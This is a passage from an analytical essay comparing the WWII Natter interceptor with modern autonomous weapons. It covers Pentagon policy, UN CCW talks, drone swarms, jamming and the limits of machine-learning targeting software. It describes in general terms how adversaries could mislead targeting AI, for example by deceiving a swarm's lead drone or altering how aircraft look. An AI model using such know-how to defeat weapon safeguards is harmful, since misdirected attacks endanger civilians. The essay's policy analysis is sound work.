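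Modern armed forces have more formal checks, though not always enough people to carry them out. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including systems that automatically identify targets. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in the field. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

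Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample. Some were at an early stage, and most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But a government that relies on control before launch needs to be able to answer these questions, and the operator who fires the weapon cannot answer them on its behalf.

### What earlier decisions cannot foresee

The main objection to relying on earlier decisions is that the people who make them cannot see the scene of the attack. Just Security accepts that no testing can predict every outcome, particularly against an enemy who adapts. Even the Natter's ground crew, who would have decided only about a minute before the attack, could not have ruled out the bombers turning or a German fighter crossing the aircraft's path.

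Limits on area, duration and target type can reduce this problem, because they reduce the number of unforeseen things a weapon can encounter. For a weapon that searches for its own targets, a rough formula is:

civilian look-alikes encountered = area searched × look-alikes per square kilometre

Suppose a drone flies at 150 km/h and scans a strip one kilometre wide for military vehicles. Suppose also that every 50 square kilometres contains one civilian vehicle that would fool its sensor. In two hours the drone would search 300 square kilometres and encounter about six such vehicles. If the commander limits the search to ten minutes, it would cover 25 square kilometres and encounter about one every two flights. If the commander also restricts it to vehicles emitting military radar signals, hardly any civilian vehicles would match.

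These limits would also make the drone find fewer real targets, and they depend on the commander's estimate, before launch, of how many look-alikes there will be. If refugees begin using the road after launch, there could be ten times as many as expected. A ten-minute limit would still reduce the harm, but it would not alert anyone to the mistake, whereas a person watching the road might notice the refugees and call off the attack.

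Limits therefore make surprises rarer, and live oversight helps with the rest. Over open sea, a tight limit may leave so few surprises that a supervisor adds almost nothing, but in a town even ten minutes could bring many. A supervisor there is useful only with enough information and time to recognise a surprise, and so faces all the problems the Patriot crews faced.

### Weapons reviews and the American directive

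Some rules already apply before launch. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires countries that have joined the protocol to examine each new weapon and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Just Security argues that nobody can do this for an AI weapon without examining its design. The protocol does not require that a person fire the weapon. A reviewer would probably not object to the Natter pilot's role, but would lack test results on where the rockets and the falling aircraft were likely to land.

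The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*. The Department of Defense issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and last updated it in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected.

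The directive does not require a person to approve each shot at the moment of firing. The word "appropriate" allows different arrangements, and commanders as well as operators can exercise the judgement, so a decision made before launch can satisfy the directive. Horowitz (2025), whom the Pentagon assigned to update the directive in 2022, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite a requirement for a human in the loop that has never existed. The Air Force therefore goes further than the general policy in promising that a human operator will decide on every weapon release by a Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

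The directive does require rigorous verification of hardware and software. In a letter to the defence secretary, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote that the directive's procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits and let people terminate their use. Trabucco and Cummings want these kinds of control before launch.

The Natter would probably fall outside the directive because its rockets were unguided munitions, which the directive does not cover, and its autopilot would have had no part in selecting a target. If a lawyer classed the whole aircraft as semi-autonomous because of its automatic climb, the pilot's choice of bomber would probably satisfy the requirement for human judgement, but the untested attack and unreliable boosters would fail the one for verification. Modern weapons can be harder to classify, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions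 Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them.

The policy may soon change. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, with annual reviews to follow. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego said the update was meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and civilians if it shortened testing or reduced the scope for human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the January 2023 text remains the latest known.

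A defence bill that a Senate panel approved in 2026 would require human judgement by law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would also make some of the directive's testing rules law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. But the bill does not define that judgement, so it would not clearly require a person to fire the weapon either.

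Suppliers can try to set their own limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive actions. The article also describes a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The dispute was over who may set a weapon's limits in advance, which the life-cycle view leaves open. A government is answerable for the war, although a supplier may know more about a model's weaknesses.

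### The UN expert group's text

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), in 2023 the treaty's members asked a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group was to draft material for an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the work and repeatedly revised a "rolling text".

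The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The Natter would not qualify, because the pilot was to do all three.

A definition based on intervention can also exclude weapons that give humans a much weaker role. If an operator pressed a button whenever a light came on, as in Article 36's example, the system's owner could argue that this was an intervention and that the rules for autonomous weapons did not apply. The owner might be wrong, because the operator would not have helped identify or select the target. But the wording gives governments a reason to put an operator at the trigger and overstate the operator's role.

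For weapons within the definition, the draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* reports that a few participants wanted to strengthen this by stressing that people must always retain judgement and control. The draft's phrase does not by itself require a person to fire the weapon. In a city, appropriate control might mean that a person approves each attack, while far out at sea it might mean limiting the area and duration of the weapon's use.

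According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the number of countries in agreement at 128. Those countries did not all agree on what the text meant. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate states that its references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also opposed using the text as the basis for a binding treaty, while more than 70 states supported it as a basis for negotiations.

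One government's interpretation does not bind the others. But when every country has to agree, each can accept an ambiguous phrase while interpreting it differently, so the September consensus was weaker than the number 128 makes it look.

### The outcome of November 2026

The Convention's Seventh Review Conference then had to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Løvold also notes that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October.

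The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press article, reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Jurist, a legal news service, adds that they put off deciding whether it would be binding.

| Text | Task | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
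| Seven states' proposal | Negotiate a protocol | 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft protocol that year |
| Schialer's proposal | Negotiate a protocol | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Adopted mandate | "Elaborate" an instrument | Work in 2027 and 2028, with the legal form to be decided after drafting |

The small changes in wording matter because a protocol to this treaty binds the countries that accept it, while an "instrument" could be a set of voluntary guidelines. Agreeing to "elaborate" a text also does not commit countries to negotiating a treaty. Still, the experts' previous task was only to formulate elements, so drafting a whole instrument is a modest step forward. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could view it optimistically or pessimistically.

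The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

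The November mandate sets the experts' agenda but imposes no requirements on weapons, such as having a person at the trigger. If the experts produce a binding protocol in 2028, it will not apply to countries that decline to join, which could include those developing the most advanced autonomous weapons.

The experts have yet to settle the details that would determine whether a future text allows a Natter-like role. The Natter would comply if the text required only that a person identify each target and fire. A requirement for adequate testing and a trained operator would exclude it, even though only the pilot could fire its weapons. That same requirement could permit an unsupervised missile if its owner had tested it thoroughly and restricted its use.

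## Where the comparison with modern autonomous weapons fails

A rule that classifies the Natter sensibly could still misclassify a modern weapon, because the Natter lacked most of the features that worry people about today's autonomous weapons. Most of the differences make its pilot look more in control than a modern operator. The middle column describes features of various modern weapons, few of which have them all.

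| Natter (as planned) | Some modern weapons | Who looks more in control |
|---|---|---|
| The machine steered | The machine also selects the target | Pilot |
| The pilot saw the target himself | The operator sees a picture that software has labelled | Pilot, in clear air |
| If he did nothing, nothing fired | If nobody stops it, the weapon fires | Pilot |
| He was aboard and in mortal danger | The operator is at a distance | Mostly the operator |
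| One person per weapon | One person for several weapons | Pilot |
| No link between him and the trigger | A radio link that an enemy can jam | Pilot |
| Gyroscopes | Learned software | Pilot, though the Natter was unreliable too |
| Bombers in formation | People or vehicles among civilians | Pilot, because his question was easier |
| No combat record | Some combat record | Neither |

### Steering and selecting

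The Natter's autopilot had no description of a bomber, so it could not have selected one as a target. It carried the pilot, who did the targeting.

In January 2026, a small drone both chose a target and attacked it on a test range in Sweden. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), it detected several objects, its software ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and it flew there and dropped an explosive. People had defined the mission and started it, and a pilot stood by on an open link but did not intervene. According to Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), the drone also relied on a map that people had drawn.

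Errors in selecting a target are harder to notice than errors in steering. The Natter's pilot would have seen empty sky if the autopilot had gone wrong. But if the Swedish drone's software had ranked the wrong vehicle first, the flight would have looked as successful as one that hit the right target until somebody inspected the wreck.

Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, doubts that such contrasts are as sharp as they look. He discusses loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect something that fits a stored description. He regards the difference between these and guided missiles as one of degree, because people write the description just as they choose a missile's target. He is right that people's earlier decisions limit what such a weapon can attack. But the Natter's pilot would have seen the bomber he was attacking, whereas a person who describes a class of vehicles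 has not seen the one that the weapon will hit.

### Looking at a labelled picture

Target-recognition software aboard Ukrainian drones can lock on from up to 2 kilometres away, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The Natter's pilot was to take over at a similar distance using only his eyes, whereas the drone's operator may see a picture in which software has already marked and named the objects.

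At that range the operator may have little to go on except the label. If the drone's camera produces a picture 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a seven-metre tank seen side-on at 2 kilometres would be about six pixels wide. A bomber with a 32-metre wingspan at the same distance would appear about 55 times as wide as the smallest detail a sharp eye can separate. The pilot could therefore have recognised his target himself, while the operator would have to trust the label, zoom in or wait until the drone was closer.

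An operator can examine an object the software has marked and reject it. Objects the software has missed are a bigger problem, because nothing draws the operator's attention to them. In Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a Ukrainian drone officer said that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly failed to detect targets that human pilots could spot. Software that misses a tank in a field might also miss a person standing next to it.

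The information behind a label may also be old or false. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) cites Richard Moyes of Article 36, who argues that human decisions stop being meaningful when nobody knows where a machine's information came from or how current it is. The article adds that an enemy could gradually distort a drone swarm's picture of its surroundings over weeks while the swarm's records stayed consistent with one another. Nobody could have tampered with the Natter pilot's eyesight in this way.

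The Natter's pilot would have lost this advantage in cloud or at night, when he would have seen nothing. A modern operator in those conditions may still have a thermal camera, a recording to replay and a colleague to ask.

### Weapons that fire unless someone stops them

Phalanx and Goalkeeper are automatic guns that protect ships from incoming missiles. As Schraagen explains, a person has to activate them, but they then fire at anything within the limits their operators have set, such as a range of speeds and angles of approach. They will destroy even a friendly object within those limits. People supervise them and can shut them down.

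If such a gun detects a missile 2 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, its crew has just under seven seconds. The Natter's pilot would have had about as long after a handover at one mile in an attack from behind. But the pilot had more control over whether an attack took place, because the Natter would not fire if he ran out of time, whereas the gun would fire if its crew did.

The ship's arrangement can still be reasonable. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, accept supervision with a veto for weapons that defend sites or vehicles with people inside, citing Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS. Most things that fly straight at a warship at 300 metres per second are missiles, and the crew may die if the gun can't fire until someone authorises it. But a computer can mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, as happened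 when a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado in 2003.

### Being aboard

The Natter's pilot saw the scene directly, without a camera or transmission delay. Each launch would also have risked a pilot's life, which might have made commanders more careful about ordering one, although the pressure to go ahead with Sieber's flight suggests otherwise.

The Natter's cockpit was a bad place to decide whether to fire. The pilot would have just come through a launch at up to 3 G and might have had to turn hard towards the bombers, whose gunners would have been shooting at him. He would have had a strong reason to fire early and dive away. A drone operator on the ground can watch a doubtful target for another half-minute at no personal risk, if the drone has enough power.

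A remote operator is usually in a better position to hold fire than a beginner in a rocket aircraft, but distance doesn't always bring safety, and it doesn't remove the strain. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia and its drone centre Rubikon have made Ukrainian drone operators a priority target. Schraagen writes that the pilots who flew drones over Afghanistan from far away often suffered from heavy workloads and moral distress.

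### Twenty approvals in two minutes

Every Natter would have carried its own pilot, so an attack by 20 Natters would have involved 20 people, each making one decision. Armed forces now want one person to operate many weapons. In RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a commentary in favour of the idea, the operator sets objectives, redirects the group and authorises attacks, but no longer flies anything. Software handles the routine navigation and coordination.

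Suppose an operator supervises 20 drones, and within the same two minutes each one finds a target and asks for approval:

120 seconds ÷ 20 approvals = 6 seconds per approval

The operator's six seconds fall within the Natter pilot's decision window of roughly three to seventeen seconds. The operator can make better use of the time, because aiming would have taken up most of the pilot's. But the operator first has to work out which drone sent the request and what its camera shows. If that takes two seconds, four are left to judge the target before turning to the next request, which is already waiting.

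If a proper check takes ten seconds, the operator can complete only 12 in the two minutes. If each drone needs the operator's command to fire, the other eight do not attack, and the operator will be tempted to rush the checks to avoid losing targets. Those eight would attack unchecked if the drones were set to fire unless vetoed. Approving all 20 together would give the operator two minutes for a single decision, but still only six seconds for each target.

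A single mistake can also affect more attacks. An operator who wrongly believes that civilians have left a village could approve all 20 attacks because of that belief. Twenty Natter pilots might all have believed the same ground crew, but each would have looked at the target separately.

The way a swarm's drones share decisions can have a similar effect. The Lieber Institute article describes three patterns. In one, each drone attacks only when its own conditions are met. In another, the attack relies on enough drones getting through, even if the rest are lost. In the third, the drones follow a leader, so an enemy who deceives the lead drone misdirects the whole swarm. Designers choose the pattern before the swarm flies, and that choice also determines at what point a person decides, if anyone does.

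Twenty simultaneous requests would be well beyond ordinary practice. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* describes a January 2026 test in Florida in which one operator sent three drones against three targets at once. At that scale, the same two minutes would allow 40 seconds per target. The Decoder, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, describes groups of three drones in Ukraine, one for reconnaissance and two carrying explosives. After a person has marked the area, the drones determine between them which one will attack and when.

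The Journal's report called such missions routine, while RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* says that swarms have not been used on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. Both could be right if the groups are common but small. Much larger groups are technically possible, since DroneXL (2026) reports that China's military showed one operator controlling 200 drones in early 2026. Approving 200 attacks at six seconds each would take 20 minutes, though approving attacks is a different task from keeping drones in the air.

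Official wording leaves unclear how much the operator does. In March 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) reported on a Pentagon request for swarms that need "minimal operator intervention" but remain under "meaningful human command". These requirements are compatible if people decide on the attacks and software does everything else. But in May, DefenseScoop (2026) quoted the company Shield AI as saying its software would let LUCAS attack drones "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention", with one operator commanding the swarm. If the software also decides on attacks, the operator may do little more than send the drones out. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026).

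### Links that fail

The Natter's trigger was within the pilot's reach, and no enemy could jam it. A drone operator's commands travel by radio unless the drone trails a cable. *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming* (TechCentral.ie, 2025) explains that widespread jamming in Ukraine often brings drones down before they reach their targets, so pilots increasingly use software that can finish the flight alone. Euromaidan Press (2026) describes long-range Ukrainian drones that switch from manual to automatic control for the final approach.

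Some weapons may have no link to an operator. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* relies on Ukrainian examinations of captured V2U drones. The examiners found enough computing power to run recognition software, but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drones. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon and continues to use it despite the civilian casualties it has caused.

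A Ukrainian case is less certain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that ten drones cut their own communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim.

Euromaidan Press concluded from more than a dozen interviews that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. But one interviewee, a developer who works for Ukraine's National Guard, said both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. The V2U drone's missing radio parts are stronger evidence than general impressions from interviews. They show that nobody was steering the drone, but the claim that it selects its own targets also rests on how it behaved in combat.

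Whoever launches a drone like that fires the weapon and cannot then stop the attack. The Natter's pilot had more control, because he could change his mind until he pressed the button. But if he mistook a German aircraft for an Allied bomber, nobody else could have stopped him. With a working link to a drone, a supervisor can call off an operator's mistaken attack.

### Errors that nobody wrote into the program

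Engineers usually train a program to recognise a tank by giving it thousands of labelled pictures, rather than by writing rules. The program adjusts a large set of internal numbers until most of its answers match the labels. It may then work well without anyone knowing which parts of a picture it relies on, so it is hard to list the conditions in which it will fail.

Changes that would hardly trouble a person can confuse such software. Euromaidan Press gives the example of snow on terrain that the software learned without snow. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian airbases in June 2025, the Russians put tyres and fresh paint on their aircraft. An analyst told Euromaidan Press that this could prevent a drone from matching the aircraft to its stored images.

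Ordinary testing may not reveal these weaknesses. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared programs that detect landmines in pictures from drones and ground robots. The programs' ranking changed when the surroundings differed from those in the training pictures, and larger programs did not reliably hold up better than smaller ones. Landmine detectors are not weapons, but targeting software has the same problem when it is moved from a test range to a new front.

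Frequent updates add to the problem. RUSI cites an estimate that drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to twelve weeks to keep up with enemy countermeasures. Showing a misidentification rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free trials, so repeating them for each update would mean running between 36 and 71 a day.

Developers report better results. The head of a German company told Euromaidan Press that its software identified Russian targets with over 80% certainty, and the president of Shield AI said in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* that munitions using its software hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts. These figures are impressive for cheap weapons under jamming, but they do not measure human control. Up to 25 of every 100 munitions could miss, and the hit rate does not show whether those land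 in empty fields or hit houses. If the German company's scores are accurate, about one in five objects that its software identifies as a target with 80% certainty is something else.

The Natter was not very predictable either, because its boosters were erratic. But its faults would mostly have killed the pilot or dropped wreckage on people below. They could not have caused the autopilot to mistake a civilian vehicle for a military target.

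### Bombers and crowded ground

The pilot could also tell military targets from civilian ones far more easily than many modern operators can. Suppose an observer recognises every military target but mistakes one civilian object in 100 for a military one. In a sky with bombers but no civilian aircraft, the observer makes no wrong attacks. On a road with ten military vehicles and 500 civilian ones, the same observer attacks all ten military vehicles and five civilian ones, so a third of the attacks are wrong.

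Even a fixed target can change while the records describing it stay the same. On the first day of the US–Iran war in 2026, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab. UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, including over 100 children younger than 12. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016. Whatever part AI played in choosing the target, someone judging that building would have had to know what had changed around it, while a Natter pilot would have needed no such research to judge a B-17 over Stuttgart.

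People on foot are harder still to judge as targets, because they can surrender in a moment and the weapon or operator has to detect it. The Natter's pilot would therefore have looked more in control than many modern operators, even if he had been no better at judging targets.

### No record of attacks

The Natter illustrates one way of dividing work between pilot and machine, but no pilot ever attacked a bomber in one, so it provides no evidence about the results of that division.

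Modern weapons do not always leave good evidence either. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard to establish later whether an attack was lawful. Designers could build such weapons to keep better records. The Lieber Institute article recommends recording when a system's sensors gave conflicting readings, what probability the system assigned to its answer and whether that answer changed, but even a complete record cannot show whether the sensors were right.

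### What carries over

Despite these differences, some features of the Natter pilot's job remain in modern autonomous weapons. Other people choose the area and the moment, which leaves the final operator a narrow choice. That operator may have only seconds to decide, and training may cover how to complete an attack but not when to doubt one. Holding fire can also mean losing the weapon for no visible gain, both with a one-way attack drone near the end of its battery and with a Natter near the end of its window. The pressure to attack should be weaker with the drone, which is cheaper and has nobody aboard, but the cause is the same.

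Anyone who wants to know how often people or machines make mistakes with modern weapons should study those weapons rather than the Natter. The comparison has so many exceptions that someone could fairly object to using it for other questions too.

The objection is less convincing when the question is what a person needs to control a weapon, because most of the differences made the pilot's task easier. He could see a plainly military target, nobody could jam his trigger, and he did not depend on software to identify what he saw. He would still have been badly prepared to catch a mistaken launch, because he had too little time and training. An operator with as little time and training, who must also rely on a labelled picture of a crowded street, is unlikely to do better.

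A modern operator who is well trained, has several minutes to decide and can look at the target again has advantages the Natter's pilot lacked. The weaknesses of the pilot's position are therefore little evidence that the operator's control is weak.

These differences also affect how much human control a modern weapon needs. Amoroso and Tamburrini would vary the rules with the weapon and its use, and they treat machine-learning software, swarming and long searches for targets as reasons to insist that a person choose each target. The Natter had none of those features and was meant to fight in skies without civilians. If a barely trained pilot with a few seconds to decide was a doubtful safeguard even in those conditions, a swarm running machine-learning software over a town would need a much better one.
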